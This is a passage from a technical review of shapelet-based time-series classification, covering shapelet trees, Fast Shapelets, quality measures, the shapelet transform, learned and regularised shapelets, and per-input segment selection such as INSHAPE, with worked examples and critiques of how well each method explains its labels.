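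The researchers chose these problems themselves, and for three of them they also split the data into training and test sets, once each. Only Gun/NoGun has a standard split, and there the tree classified 3 more of the 150 recordings correctly than nearest neighbour did. Lines and colleagues' own version of the tree reached 89.3 per cent on the same recordings, below the nearest-neighbour result.

Lines and colleagues also report nearest-neighbour accuracy with DTW for nine of their datasets. Their shapelet tree was more accurate on two, Coffee (96.4 per cent against 92.9) and FaceFour (84.1 against 81.8), and less accurate on the other seven. On Adiac, which has 37 classes, its accuracy was 29.9 per cent against 61.1. Their program searched only a range of candidate lengths estimated from small samples, so it may have missed some good segments. Even so, the results suggest that the four case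 studies favoured the method, because the researchers had picked problems for them in which a short stretch distinguishes the classes, and a shapelet tree suits such problems.

### Combining shapelets with "and" and "or"

Testing for the presence of one shapelet is sometimes not enough to tell two classes apart. In cricket, an umpire signals a no-ball by raising one arm sideways to shoulder height and a wide by raising both. If the recordings from both wrists are joined end to end into one series, the same rise appears once for a no-ball and twice for a wide, so its presence alone doesn't distinguish them.

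Mueen and colleagues therefore combine shapelets. For "A and B", the program measures a series' distance to both and uses the larger one, which is below the threshold only if both are. For "A or B", it uses the smaller one. The rest of the search stays the same. If the best single shapelet leaves members of some class on both sides of the threshold, the program looks for another shapelet whose matches don't overlap those of the existing one, and keeps the combination if it raises the gain.

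The combinations need limits, because a program that could join any number of segments with "or" could take one segment from every series of a class. Each series would be at distance 0 from its own segment, and the rule would fit the training data even though the program had found nothing the series share. Mueen and colleagues allow at most four shapelets, joined either all by "and" or all by "or", with one common threshold.

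On 98 test signals from the umpires, a single shapelet classified 44.9 per cent correctly, worse than tossing a coin. Two shapelets joined by "and" classified 95.9 per cent correctly, and nearest neighbour with DTW 99.0 per cent. On 64 new signals recorded with a smartphone, some of them made left-handed, the two shapelets got 57 right and nearest neighbour with DTW got 56.

In another test, a robot dog walked on carpet or cement while a sensor recorded its acceleration. The combination reached 96.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.3 for a single shapelet and 72.6 for DTW. The paper lists 20 test and 601 training recordings, but these numbers must be swapped, because accuracy on 20 recordings can only be a multiple of 5 per cent.

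According to the paper's table, its "or" combination was less accurate than nearest neighbour at telling apart two people who draw the same password pattern with a pen. The combination reached 70.2 per cent, compared with 71.8 for plain DTW and 74.1 for DTW with a band, although the paper states that the combination beats nearest neighbour.

A combination of shapelets explains more than a single shapelet does, because a display can mark each matching stretch, but the combination still does not record which pattern came first. *INSHAPE* (2026), a method that picks segments for each input separately, similarly criticises earlier searches for judging segments one at a time and ignoring how their order affects the class.

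### Searching through words

Even with pruning, the exact search was too slow for large datasets. *Fast Shapelets* (Rakthanmanon and Keogh, 2013) replaced most of it with a search through short words, each representing a segment. To make a word, the program normalises the segment, cuts it into equal pieces, averages each piece and writes down a letter for the average. With four letters, *a* stands for an average below −0.67, *b* for one between −0.67 and 0, *c* for one between 0 and 0.67, and *d* for anything higher. This technique is called symbolic aggregate approximation (SAX).

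Words are quick to compare, but two nearly identical segments can receive different words if one average falls just across a boundary. In the paper's example, two lizard skulls produce the words *adbac* and *acbac*. To catch such pairs, the program hides a few randomly chosen letters of every word and counts the words that now match. With the first two letters hidden, both become *bac*. The program repeats this ten times with different letters hidden.

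A word that often matches words from one class and seldom matches words from the other probably represents a good shapelet. The program takes the ten highest-scoring words, returns to the original values they represent, and computes the information gain of only those ten segments. It does this for every length and keeps the best segment overall.

Rakthanmanon and Keogh compared this with the search of Mueen and colleagues on 45 UCR datasets. The older program failed to finish within 24 hours on 13 of them. On the other 32, the two methods were about equally accurate, and the new one was up to 2,030 times faster. The new search saved the most time on the Wafer dataset, where it took 23 seconds and the older one took more than 12 hours.

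They also checked whether a user could tell in advance when shapelets would help. Using only the training data, they predicted for each of the 45 datasets whether shapelets would beat nearest neighbour with Euclidean distance. They wrongly predicted a win for shapelets only once, and shapelets lost that case by a tiny margin. In eight cases they failed to predict a small advantage for shapelets.

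Fast Shapelets is not guaranteed to find the shapelet with the highest gain. It chooses which letters to hide at random, so two runs on the same data can return different shapelets. This hardly affects accuracy, which stayed between about 93 and 94 per cent on a large set of starlight recordings when the researchers varied the settings. It matters more to someone who wants to understand the classification, because a different run may give a different explanation.

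### Other ways to score a candidate

When there are several classes, information gain can favour segments from a class that is easy to recognise. Many segments separate that class from the rest, so they all score highly. A program that keeps the best few may then have several segments that capture the same feature and none that identify the harder classes. Bostrom and Bagnall (2015) proposed scoring a segment only by how well it separates its own class from all the others.

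Information gain also does not depend on the class of the series a segment was cut from. A segment from a series of class A can score highest because the series of class B lie close to it. A reader who sees the segment and its source would naturally take it as typical of A. It is safer to check which class lies within the threshold distance of the segment.

The silhouette score, which Charane, Ceccarello and Gamper (2024), in *Shapelet Evaluation for Time Series Classification*, borrowed from the study of clusters, avoids this. Let *a* be the average matching distance from a segment to the series of its own class, and *b* the average to all other series. The score is

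s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score runs from −1 to 1. A segment at an average distance of 1 from its own class and 4 from the others scores 0.75. If the two averages are equal, it scores 0. The formula needs no threshold, so the program does not have to sort the distances.

For each of 94 UCR datasets, Charane and colleagues ranked the same random candidates by each of three measures and trained ordinary classifiers on the distances to the top-ranked candidates. The third measure was the F-statistic, which compares how much the distances vary between classes with how much they vary within them. With 100 shapelets per class, the choice of measure made almost no difference. With five per class, the silhouette score usually gave the most accurate classifiers, often by a wide margin. On an artificial dataset with three classes, it reached 97.9 per cent accuracy, while the other two measures were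 near 42. The results with five per class matter more for explanation, because people won't read the 300 shapelets that 100 per class would produce for three classes.

Scoring a dataset's candidates took 1.8 milliseconds on average with the silhouette score, 4.8 with the F-statistic and 1,592 with information gain. But Li et al. (2025), in *A literature survey of shapelet quality measures for time series classification*, conclude that the alternatives to information gain do not speed up the search by orders of magnitude. Most of the search time is spent computing distances, which almost every measure requires. They found 20 measures in 93 papers. Information gain is still the most common, and accuracy is about the same within each group of measures.

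Newer programs save time on computing distances instead. *ShapeCond* (2026) still ranks candidates by information gain, but it looks for a match only near the candidate's position in its own series, so the time needed to compute a distance no longer grows with the length of the series. A match is then evidence that the shape occurred at about that time, and the program ignores the same shape elsewhere.

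### Ties and near-duplicates

Information gain depends only on how many series of each class fall on either side of the threshold, so it can take only a limited number of values. The Gun/NoGun training set has 24 recordings with a gun and 26 without, which allows 25 × 27 = 675 combinations of counts on the left of a threshold. With 50 recordings of 150 steps and a minimum candidate length of 3, the search has 551,300 candidates, an average of more than 800 per combination. Several candidates are therefore likely to share the highest gain, and Ye and Keogh report that ties are common in small datasets.

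Ye and Keogh suggest breaking ties by choosing the longest candidate, the shortest, or the one with the widest margin between the classes. Mueen and colleagues choose the one with the largest gap between the average distances on the two sides of the split. Without such a rule, the result depends on the search order. Ye and Keogh's pseudocode generates the longest segments first and replaces the best candidate only when another has a strictly higher gain, so it keeps the longest. Lines and colleagues restate the algorithm with the shortest segments first, so the same replacement rule keeps the shortest.

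Many candidates are also nearly identical, because moving a window by one step changes it very little and other series of the same class contain similar stretches. In *Scalable Discovery of Time-Series Shapelets*, Grabocka, Wistuba and Schmidt-Thieme (2015) drew candidates at random and skipped any that resembled an earlier one. This let them skip an average of 99.14 per cent of candidates across 45 UCR datasets. Their threshold for similarity was loose, and on some datasets a quarter of all random pairs counted as similar. The program still chose good shapelets from the few candidates that remained, with the first one drawn from each group of similar segments representing the rest.

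*Ultra-Fast Shapelets for Time Series Classification* (2015) draws segments at random instead of searching carefully, and gets about the same accuracy. This probably works because a pattern that distinguishes a class occurs in many of its series, so a random sample is likely to contain a copy.

When Lines and colleagues collect several shapelets from a dataset, they discard any segment that overlaps a better one from the same series. Similar segments from other series stay in, so a list of the five best shapelets may show one movement by one actor five times.

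Segments that look equally good in training can perform quite differently on new data. A tutorial for STUMPY, a software library for time series, picks ten Gun/NoGun segments of 38 steps that lie close to some other recording of their own class and far from every recording of the other class. Used alone, each correctly labelled between 80.7 and 93.3 per cent of the test recordings. The tutorial presents the best of these figures as the result, but identifying that segment required looking at the test data.

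The difference is wider on the ECGFiveDays dataset, which contains heartbeats from one patient on two different days, with only 23 for training and 861 for testing. The shapelet found by Rakthanmanon and Keogh labelled 99.4 per cent of the test beats correctly, against 79.7 per cent for nearest neighbour. It covers the T wave, which follows the main spike as the heart muscle recovers. According to the cardiologist Helga Van Herle, a delay in that wave is the only medically significant difference between the two classes. The shapelet tree of Lines and colleagues reached only 77.5 per cent on the same data.

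The two programs differ in several ways, but the small training set is a likely explanation. Many segments can separate 23 beats perfectly, some by chance, and the training data don't identify which of them cover the T wave. A cardiologist who saw only the winning segment could not know how many others had tied with it. The program has all the scores and could show the best few segments from different parts of the beat. If these pointed to different waves, the cardiologist would have reason to doubt the top one.

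## Using many shapelets and learning their shapes

A program can keep the best few segments and classify with all of them together. Lines and colleagues built the shapelet transform on this idea. They objected that the shapelet tree repeats the slow search within every branch, and that decision trees tend to overfit the training data, so other classifiers often outperform them.

The shapelet transform separates the search for shapelets from classification. It searches the training set once, keeps the *k* best shapelets, and replaces each series with a list of its matching distances to them. With *k* = 10, a Gun/NoGun recording of 150 steps becomes a list of 10 numbers, and any ordinary classifier can learn from such lists.

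The program removes overlapping segments only after it has scored a whole series. If it removed them as it went along, a new segment might replace two earlier ones that it overlaps, and then be replaced by a better segment that overlaps only one of those two. The other would be lost even though it doesn't overlap the better segment.

To check that the separation did not reduce accuracy, Lines and colleagues trained an ordinary decision tree on the distances and compared it with the original shapelet tree on 26 datasets. The original was more accurate on 13, the new tree was more accurate on 12, and they tied on one. The transform was also quicker to build where a tree needs several searches, taking about 20 hours instead of 30 on the Trace dataset. Of the eight classifiers they compared, a linear support vector machine, which adds up weighted distances, had the best average rank.

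### How each shapelet contributes

A linear classifier multiplies each distance by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and chooses the class from the sign of the total. The ten best shapelets that Lines and colleagues extracted from Gun/NoGun fell into two groups. One group came from recordings with a gun and covered the moment when the arm rises. The other covered the lowering of the arm, as Ye and Keogh's single shapelet did.

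Suppose a program keeps three such shapelets. A covers the rise of the arm with a gun, and B and C cover the dip at the end of two recordings without one. A positive total means "Gun", and the constant is 0.5. With invented numbers, a new recording might look like this:

| Shapelet | Weight | Distance | Weight × distance | Average distance in training | Contribution relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
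| A (rise, gun) | −1.5 | 0.4 | −0.60 | 1.4 | +1.50 |
| B (dip, no gun) | 1.0 | 2.0 | +2.00 | 1.2 | +0.80 |
| C (dip, no gun) | 0.8 | 1.8 | +1.44 | 1.1 | +0.56 |

The total is 0.5 − 0.60 + 2.00 + 1.44 = 3.34, so the label is "Gun". The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns this total into a probability of 0.97.

The products in the fourth column explain the label poorly. The recording matches A closely, which is the best evidence for a gun, yet A's product is negative. A's weight is negative because a small distance to A should favour "Gun", and a distance can't fall below zero, so A can never raise the total. The last column fixes this by multiplying each weight by the distance minus its average in the training data. A recording with average distances would score 0.48, and the three contributions add 2.86, giving 3.34 again. A is now the main reason for the label, as a person would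 expect.

B and C show another difficulty. They cover the same movement, so their distances rise and fall together, and the labels hardly depend on how the classifier divides the weight between them. If the two distances were identical, weights of 1.8 and 0 would give the same labels as 1.0 and 0.8. So would 3.0 and −1.2, but the negative weight would make one of the two dips look like evidence for a gun. Most linear classifiers penalise large weights and therefore divide the weight evenly, so one strong reason looks to the reader like two moderate ones.

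Lines and colleagues noticed that some of their shapelets were very similar and suggested grouping them. *Classification of time series by shapelet transformation* (Hills, Lines and colleagues, 2014) groups similar shapelets after the transform to make the result easier to read. The thesis *Mining time-series data using discriminative subsequences* groups shapelets by the minimum description length principle, which selects the grouping with the shortest description, so the user does not have to choose the number of groups.

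### What the distances leave out

The list of distances doesn't record where each shapelet matches or in what order the matches occur. Take the shapelets (0, 2, 0), an upward spike, and (0, −2, 0), a downward spike. The series (0, 2, 0, −2, 0) and (0, −2, 0, 2, 0) contain the same two spikes in opposite orders. Both series match both shapelets exactly, so both become the list (0, 0), and no classifier can tell them apart from the list. A longer shapelet that covers both spikes would separate them, provided the search finds it.

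A reader also loses the overview as the number of shapelets grows. By default, Lines and colleagues used half as many shapelets as the series has steps, which makes 75 for Gun/NoGun. They also tried choosing the number by cross-validation, repeatedly training on four fifths of the training data and testing on the rest. When several numbers did equally well, they took the largest, because it gave slightly more accurate classifiers than the middle or smallest one. The smallest would have been better for someone who has to read the result.

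### Random shapelets with gaps

Picking segments at random gives about the same accuracy as searching for them, but only with a large number of segments. Guillaume, Vrain and Elloumi (2021), in *Random Dilated Shapelet Transform*, use 10,000 by default. Each has only 11 values, but the values need not come from neighbouring steps. A shapelet with dilation *d* compares its values with every *d*-th value of the series:

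f(i) = √((xᵢ − s₁)² + (xᵢ₊d − s₂)² + … + (xᵢ₊(l−1)d − sₗ)²)

Here *i* is the starting step and *l* the number of values in the shapelet. With *d* = 1 this is the ordinary distance. With *d* = 2 the program skips one step between neighboring values. Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall (2023) compare this to reducing the number of readings per second in *Bake off redux*. In a Gun/NoGun recording, *d* can be as large as 13, and the 11 values then span 131 of the 150 steps.

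To make one shapelet, the program picks a dilation, a training series and a starting step at random and copies the corresponding 11 values. Small dilations are more likely than large ones. The program also z-normalises with a probability of 0.8.

Dilation lets a short shapelet cover a long movement, but it makes the picture harder to read. The shapelet (0, 2, 0) with *d* = 3 exactly matches both the smooth hill (0, 0.7, 1.3, 2, 1.3, 0.7, 0) and the jagged series (0, 5, −4, 2, 7, −3, 0), because the first, fourth and seventh values of each are 0, 2 and 0. If a display joins the shapelet's three values with a line, the reader sees a hill in both cases. Drawing them as unconnected dots would be more accurate.

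Skipping values can also hide a rapid rhythm. The series 1, −1, 1, −1, 1 alternates at every step, but with *d* = 2 the program reads only 1, 1, 1, a flat line. The same effect makes a turning wheel appear to stand still in a film.

In return, the method restores two things that the matching distance discards. It records three numbers for each shapelet and series:

- the smallest distance;
- the step at which the smallest distance occurs, an idea that Guillaume and colleagues took from earlier work on localised shapelets;
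- the number of starting steps at which the distance is below a threshold λ.

The third number depends on the threshold λ, which the program sets by taking a series of the same class as the shapelet, measuring the distance at every starting step, and choosing a value between the 5th and the 10th percentile of those distances. A Gun/NoGun recording with *d* = 1 has 140 starting steps, so this choice puts about 7 to 14 of them below the threshold. Neighbouring starting steps often match almost equally well, so one broad hill can count as several occurrences.

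If a recording has two stretches that match almost equally well, a little noise can move the best match from step 20 to step 120, and the position's contribution then changes sixfold. A linear classifier can learn from the position that a later match makes a class more likely, but not that a match near step 60 makes it more likely.

With 10,000 shapelets, the classifier uses 30,000 numbers per series and 30,000 weights per class. For a dataset of coffee samples, Guillaume and colleagues plot the shapelet with the largest weight for one class over two test series, along with the distribution of its three numbers. They also plot how the weights spread across the three kinds of number and the dilations. They call this a basic interpretation and want a more formal one. Interpretation is difficult because even the largest of 30,000 weights may account for very little of the total.

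### Learning the shape itself

In 2014 Josif Grabocka and three colleagues learned shapelets instead of taking them from the data. Their program treated a shapelet's values as unknowns, like the classifier's weights, and adjusted both to get the labels right. According to the abstract on VideoLectures' *Learning Time-Series Shapelets* page, the program does not have to try many candidates, and it finds shapelets that work well together, whereas a search scores each one alone.

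Grabocka, in *Time-series Classification*, a set of lecture slides, explains the method for two classes, labelled 0 and 1. The user chooses the number of shapelets *K* and their length *L*. The total for a series is a weighted sum, as in the table above:

Ŷ = W₀ + W₁M₁ + … + W_K M_K

M₁ to M_K are the matching distances, here the mean of the squared gaps. The logistic function turns Ŷ into a probability, and the logistic loss measures how wrong it is:

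loss = −Y ln σ(Ŷ) − (1 − Y) ln(1 − σ(Ŷ))

If the true label *Y* is 1, the loss is 0.03 when the predicted probability is 0.97 and 2.3 when it is 0.1. The program also adds a penalty on large weights.

Gradient descent then reduces the loss in small steps. For every weight and shapelet value, the program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the number slightly in the direction that lowers it. This requires formulas that change smoothly, but the matching distance is a minimum over windows, which does not. A tiny change in the shapelet can make a different window the closest one, and the direction that lowers the loss then changes abruptly.

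Grabocka therefore replaces the minimum with the soft minimum, a weighted average of the distances D₁ to D_J at all *J* windows:

soft minimum = (D₁e^(αD₁) + … + D_J e^(αD_J)) / (e^(αD₁) + … + e^(αD_J))

The parameter α is zero or negative and controls the sharpness. The more negative it is, the more weight goes to the smallest distances. The shapelet (0, 2, 0) and the series (1, 0, 2, 1, 0) gave squared distances of 9, 1 and 5, and dividing by the length 3 gives 3, 0.333 and 1.667. The true minimum is 0.333, and the soft minimum approaches it as α falls:

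| α | Soft minimum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.667 |
| −1 | 0.736 |
| −5 | 0.335 |
| −100 | 0.333 |

At α = 0, the result is the plain average of all the windows' distances. *LearningShapelets* in the Python library pyts uses α = −100 by default. The setting also affects the explanation, because a display usually highlights the closest window. At α = −100, the classifier uses that window's distance. At α = −1, it would use 0.736, a mixture of all three windows' distances, so the highlighted match would be only part of the reason.

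Kidger, Morrill and Lyons (2020), in *Generalised Interpretable Shapelets for Irregular Time Series*, consider the soft minimum unnecessary because the ordinary minimum has a well-defined gradient except at exact ties, which hardly ever occur.

One round of learning shows how a shapelet changes. If only the closest window counts, the update rule that Lipiński, in *Time Series Classification with Shapelets*, writes out comes down to this for each value *s* of the shapelet and the value *t* it matches:

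new s = s − η × (σ(Ŷ) − Y) × W × (2/L) × (s − t)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. In the example, η and the constant are both 1, and the weight is −2, so closeness to the shapelet favours class 1. The closest window is (0, 2, 1), the total is 1 − 2 × 0.333 = 0.333, and the probability of class 1 is 0.583.

If the series belongs to class 1, the rule changes the shapelet's third value, the only one that differs from the window, from 0 to 0.56. The shapelet becomes (0, 2, 0.56) and resembles the series more closely. If the series belongs to class 0, the rule changes the third value from 0 to −0.78 to increase the distance. The shapelet becomes (0, 2, −0.78), although no value in the series is negative.

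The program repeats these updates for every training series, often for hundreds of rounds. Grabocka's slides show two shapelets for Gun/NoGun at the start and after 400 and 800 rounds. The first shapelet begins as a shallow wave with values of a few tenths and grows to several times that size.

### Shapelets that resemble nothing

The second update shows the cause of the problem. The loss falls when a shapelet's distances separate the classes better, but no term in it favors shapelets that look like real segments. If the segments of one class all have the value 1 at some step and those of the other class have the value 2, a shapelet with the value 10 at that step gives gaps of 9 and 8, which separate the classes perfectly even though the shapelet resembles neither class.

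Wang, Emonet and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Shapelets for Time Series Classification through Adversarial Regularization*, point out that learned shapelets often don't resemble any part of a real series, so a user cannot tell which behaviour in the series led to the label. Shapelets found by search, even uninteresting ones, are pieces of recorded series.

Kidger and colleagues learned shapelets in the usual way for the PenDigits dataset, which describes each handwritten digit by eight pen positions. They drew the most important shapelet for each of the ten digits over the training example most similar to it. The digits 0 and 1 shared a shapelet. For five digits, the example most similar to the shapelet was a different digit. Only the shapelets for 3 and 4 seemed to show something distinctive, and the others looked like "little more than random noise". The classifier was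 still right on 97.5 per cent of the test digits.

The freedom that causes the defect can also improve accuracy. *Efficient Learning of Timeseries Shapelets* (Hou, Kwok and Zurada, 2016) found learned shapelets the most accurate of nine methods on average and attributes this to their flexibility, since the other methods can only choose existing segments.

### A second network that checks for realism

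Wang and colleagues try to keep learned shapelets realistic by training two neural networks against each other. The first classifies. It slides its shapelets along the series and passes the strongest response of each one to a weighted sum. The second network, the discriminator, receives short segments and learns to tell the shapelets from real pieces of the training series. Each round of training has three stages:

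1. The program adjusts the classifier, including the shapelets, to label the training series correctly.
2. It adjusts the discriminator to give real segments high scores and shapelets low ones.
3. It adjusts the shapelets so that the discriminator gives them higher scores.

The third stage makes the shapelets look more like real data, while the first keeps them useful for telling classes apart. Training runs for 8,000 rounds. For two classes, the network has 120 shapelets, with lengths of one fifth, two fifths and three fifths of the series.

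To explain a label, the method multiplies each shapelet's response by its weight and shows the three shapelets with the greatest discriminative power. A strong match gives a large response, so the products avoid the problem with distances, where a strong match gives a value near zero. However, the score that ranks the shapelets squares its terms, so it shows how strongly a shapelet separates the classes but not which class it favours. The three shapelets shown are also a fair summary only if the other 117 contribute little.

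The network computes the response by multiplying the values of the shapelet by those of the window and adding up the products, rather than by measuring a distance. With the shapelet (0, 2, 0), an exact copy gets a response of 4, but the flat window (5, 5, 5) gets 10. Wang and colleagues treat a higher response as greater similarity, which holds only among windows of about the same magnitude. A realistic shapelet can therefore have its highest response to a window that looks quite different from it.

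The evidence that the shapelets became realistic is visual. One series of plots shows a shapelet for a wine dataset changing from a shape unlike any real segment into a plausible one as the losses of both networks approach zero. For nine datasets, the researchers plot the top three shapelets from their method and from ordinary shapelet learning over the training series that match them best, and theirs fit visibly better. They also trained the classifier without the discriminator, and on the five datasets they show, its shapelets were as unrealistic as the earlier method's, which is good evidence that the discriminator made the difference. Adding the discriminator lowered the average accuracy over 85 datasets from 80 to 76 per cent.

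The plots do not measure how closely the shapelets resemble real data, and no cardiologist or other expert judged them. The discriminator receives segments of all classes together, so it can make a shapelet look like a real piece of a heartbeat, but not necessarily a piece of the kind of heartbeat the shapelet counts as evidence for.

### A penalty instead of a second network

Kidger and colleagues propose a simpler remedy. They add to the loss the distance from each shapelet to its nearest training series, multiplied by a small number γ. A shapelet can still move away from real data, but the penalty grows with the distance. Unlike the discriminator, which scores how plausible a shapelet looks in general, this penalty ties each shapelet to a particular series that a display can show beside it.

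On PenDigits, each digit then had its own most important shapelet, which was close to an example of that digit. The shapelets for 5 and 6 looked almost alike but ran in opposite directions, matching how people draw the lower loops of the two digits. The shapelet for 7 was a stroke that no other digit has in that direction and place, which the researchers saw only after tracing digits in the air. Accuracy was 97.3 per cent, almost the same as with the shapelets that looked like noise.

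In recordings of spoken words, the shapelet for "left" captured the sound "eft", and a listener could hear it.

The comparison with ordinary learned shapelets does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the new method also learned the length of each shapelet and how much weight to give each channel. The researchers also chose γ by lowering it until accuracy on the test data stopped improving, so the reported accuracies may be slightly too high.

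The classifier uses the logarithm of each distance rather than the distance itself, which makes the explanation easier to read. Halving a distance then always has the same effect, whether it falls from 2 to 1 or from 0.2 to 0.1. A close match therefore counts strongly, and a large negative weight means the series should resemble the shapelet.

### Learning where to cut

Hou and colleagues avoid unrealistic shapelets by learning a segment's position rather than its values. They assign a weight to each time step. To score a set of weights, they compute the weighted sum of each training series, square it, and average the squares within each class. They look for weights that make this average large for one class and small for the other.

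Without further conditions, nearly every step would get its own number. The fused lasso prevents this with two penalties. One grows with the size of the numbers and pushes most of them to exactly zero, and the other grows with the differences between neighbours and makes them equal. The result might be (0, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0), which marks steps 3 to 5 as informative. The program then cuts these steps out of every training series of the class, so each shapelet is a real segment, and gives the matching distances to a linear support vector machine.

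This method took 0.1 seconds on Gun/NoGun, compared with 277 seconds for learned shapelets, and 5.9 seconds on Adiac, compared with more than 17 hours. Its average accuracy rank was 2.6, second to learned shapelets at 2.0.

The method assumes that the informative stretch comes at about the same time in every series, because a pattern that shifts in time will not stand out in the averages. The method also produces many nearly identical shapelets. With one stretch for each class, the 50 Gun/NoGun training recordings yield 50 shapelets. A reader would learn more from a plot of the two stretches with the segments of each class overlaid.

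### Learning the length

Learned shapelets need a length before training, and this choice affects how readers interpret them. If a shapelet is too long, it includes stretches unrelated to the class, and readers may see meaning in them. If it is too short, it matches almost anywhere.

A shapelet's length is hard to learn because it is a whole number. Gradient descent works by calculating how a tiny change would affect the loss, but a shapelet of 20 steps cannot grow to 20.1. Kidger and colleagues solve this by treating the series and the shapelet as continuous curves, with straight lines between the recorded points. A curve can have any length, so the program can calculate how stretching it slightly would change the loss.

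They tested this on three datasets, with 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the values removed. Learning started from the length that had done worst in a search over several lengths. The final accuracy was about as good as with the best fixed length. In nine comparisons, the learned lengths were at or near the top in six and the best fixed lengths in seven.

*Time-series Shapelets with Learnable Lengths* (2023) learns a shapelet's length together with its shape and the classifier, for problems with two classes. Its training steps can be interpreted by how close the shapelet is to series of the class it represents and to series of the other class. The abstract reports better class separation, shorter training and more interpretable shapelets on the two-class UCR datasets. A shapelet of the ideal length can still look like noise, so learning the length does not by itself remove that original defect.

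### Real segments that may not matter

Work from 2025 and 2026 addresses the defect in two other ways. *ShapeX* (2025), a post hoc method, challenges the idea that resemblance is enough. It compares its shapelets with those of ShapeFormer, an earlier model whose shapelets closely match real stretches of the series, and finds that many of those stretches do not decide the class. ShapeX's own shapelets overlap more with stretches marked in advance as decisive. This test is stricter than visual likeness, but it works only on data whose decisive stretches are already known.

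*INSHAPE* takes its shapelets from the series it is classifying, as unbroken segments that do not overlap. Every shapelet is part of the recording in front of the reader, so the method avoids the defect of learned shapelets and the gaps that dilation leaves. On a heartbeat dataset, the segments it selected most often coincided with the main spike, where a cardiologist would look. But a segment of the input looks real even when the program has picked the wrong one, so its appearance no longer helps a reader notice a mistake.

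## Choosing segments separately for each input

*INSHAPE* chooses segments from each input because shapelets shared across a whole dataset often fit individual series badly. A shared shapelet has to suit many series, so it may be a smoothed shape that none of them follows closely. Several shapelets marked on one series also often overlap, and the reader cannot tell which one matters.

*INSHAPE* measures this overlap for three earlier shapelet methods on the 128 UCR datasets. With only the three most heavily weighted shapelets of each method, 26 to 44 per cent of the time steps lay under more than one shapelet, compared with 77 to 97 per cent with all of them. Showing only three would misrepresent these classifiers, because they rely on the rest. They classified 34 to 42 per cent of the test series correctly with three shapelets and 63 to 74 per cent with the full set. Part of that drop may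 come from the test itself, because it used weights learned for the full set, which suit three shapelets poorly.

### Cutting, selecting and classifying

INSHAPE first cuts the series at the points where its behaviour changes. An algorithm called PELT chooses the cuts that minimise

(sum of the costs of all segments) + β × (number of cuts)

A segment has a low cost if its values are alike. If the cost is the sum of squared distances from the segment's mean, the series (0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5) has a cost of 37.5 as one segment and 0 if cut in the middle, so the program makes the cut whenever β is below 37.5. Cuts are close together where the series jumps and far apart where it is smooth. On 18 datasets, INSHAPE's accuracy was 86.8 per cent with PELT and at most 79.9 per cent with segments of equal length.

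A neural network called the selector then receives one segment at a time and returns the probability of keeping it. The program draws a yes or a no with that probability and replaces every rejected segment with zeros. Another network, the predictor, labels the series from what remains. Because the zeros keep every segment in position, the predictor can use the order and spacing of the segments, which a list of matching distances leaves out. INSHAPE includes a test on artificial series with one upward and one downward peak, where the class depended only on which came first. Four methods that use matching distances, limited to shapelets as long as one peak, classified 52 to 53 per cent of the series correctly, barely better than guessing.

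Training adjusts the selector and the predictor together to minimise the average, over the training series, of

loss(y, h(x ⊙ g)) + λ‖g‖₀

Here *x* is the series, *y* its label, *h* the predictor, and *g* a mask with 1 at the selected steps and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means step-by-step multiplication, and the last term penalises selecting more. For example, if the loss for a heartbeat is 0.10 with the main spike and the wave after it, and 0.12 with the spike alone, then a penalty of λ = 0.1 per segment gives totals of 0.30 and 0.22, so training favours the spike alone. A yes-or-no draw has no gradient, so the program uses an estimated gradient.

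INSHAPE describes the penalty as a limit on the number of segments, but in the formula ‖g‖₀ counts time steps. Ten selected steps would then incur a penalty of 1.0, more than the loss of 0.69 from guessing between two classes, so training would tend to select nothing. The program presumably counts segments instead.

On the UCR datasets, the method selected an average of 2.4 segments per series, which together covered 49 per cent of the series. A cardiologist given half a heartbeat as the explanation still has to work out which feature of it matters.

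### Unselected segments that still count

INSHAPE's highlighted segments account for the label only because it replaces everything else with zeros. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Soft Sparse Shapes for Efficient Time-Series Classification*, consider this wasteful because the discarded segments may contain useful evidence. Their model, SoftShape, turns overlapping segments of equal length into embeddings, gives each one a score between 0 and 1, and multiplies it by that score. It keeps the highest-scoring embeddings separate, adds the others together into a single embedding, and passes them all to the classifier.

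Suppose six segments score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and the program keeps the top two separate. The other four enter the sum with weights that total 1.2, more than the best segment's 0.9. A display that marks only the top two would leave out evidence that may have decided the label. SoftShape also mixes the embeddings in each layer, so a score in a later layer depends on more than one segment.

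INSHAPE compares SoftShape with a version that drops the low-scoring segments. Average accuracy on the UCR datasets was 84.0 per cent for the original and 78.2 per cent for the reduced version, so the low-scoring segments do contribute to accuracy.

### From a highlight to a comparison

Highlighting a segment of the input shows where the evidence lies, but it does not compare the input with a known case. INSHAPE adds a comparison after training. It collects the selected segments of all training series and groups them within each class using FastDTW, a fast approximation of DTW that can compare segments of different lengths. It tries 5 to 15 groups per class, keeps the number with the best silhouette score, and removes near-duplicates. The average of each group becomes a population shapelet, and a display can show each selected segment beside its closest population shapelet.

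In ECG5000, a dataset of five kinds of heartbeat, this shows how two classes differ. Beats in both classes often contain the same population shapelet early on. Later segments mostly match one shapelet in one class, while more of them match a different shapelet in the other.

The selection of segments is a built-in explanation, but the comparison with population shapelets is post hoc because the predictor never uses the distance to them. A population shapelet is an average and may look like none of the segments in its group, so a display should also show the recorded segment closest to it.

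INSHAPE tests its population shapelets by replacing every selected segment with the closest shapelet, stretched or compressed to fit. Accuracy on 18 datasets was 81.5 per cent, which the paper presents as evidence that the shapelets preserve what separates the classes. But the replacement leaves the zeros outside the segments in place, and the predictor can use their positions to identify the label.

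### Passing the label through the selection

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, demonstrated this problem with images of handwritten digits. They trained a selector together with a predictor and allowed the selector to pass on only one pixel of each image. The predictor still classified 96.0 per cent of the digits correctly. A single pixel's value contains almost no information about the digit, but its position can encode the digit. The selector recognises the digit from the whole image and picks a pixel whose position stands for that digit, and the predictor learns this code during training.

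They also proved that the training objective rewards this. If the input determines the label with certainty and has at least as many features as there are classes, the best solution selects at most one feature. To detect the code, they trained a separate predictor on randomly masked images, so that it could not learn what the selector's choices meant. Given the same single pixels, it was right 11.4 per cent of the time, about as often as a random guess among ten digits. Training a new predictor on the selector's own choices would not expose the code, because the new predictor could learn it too.

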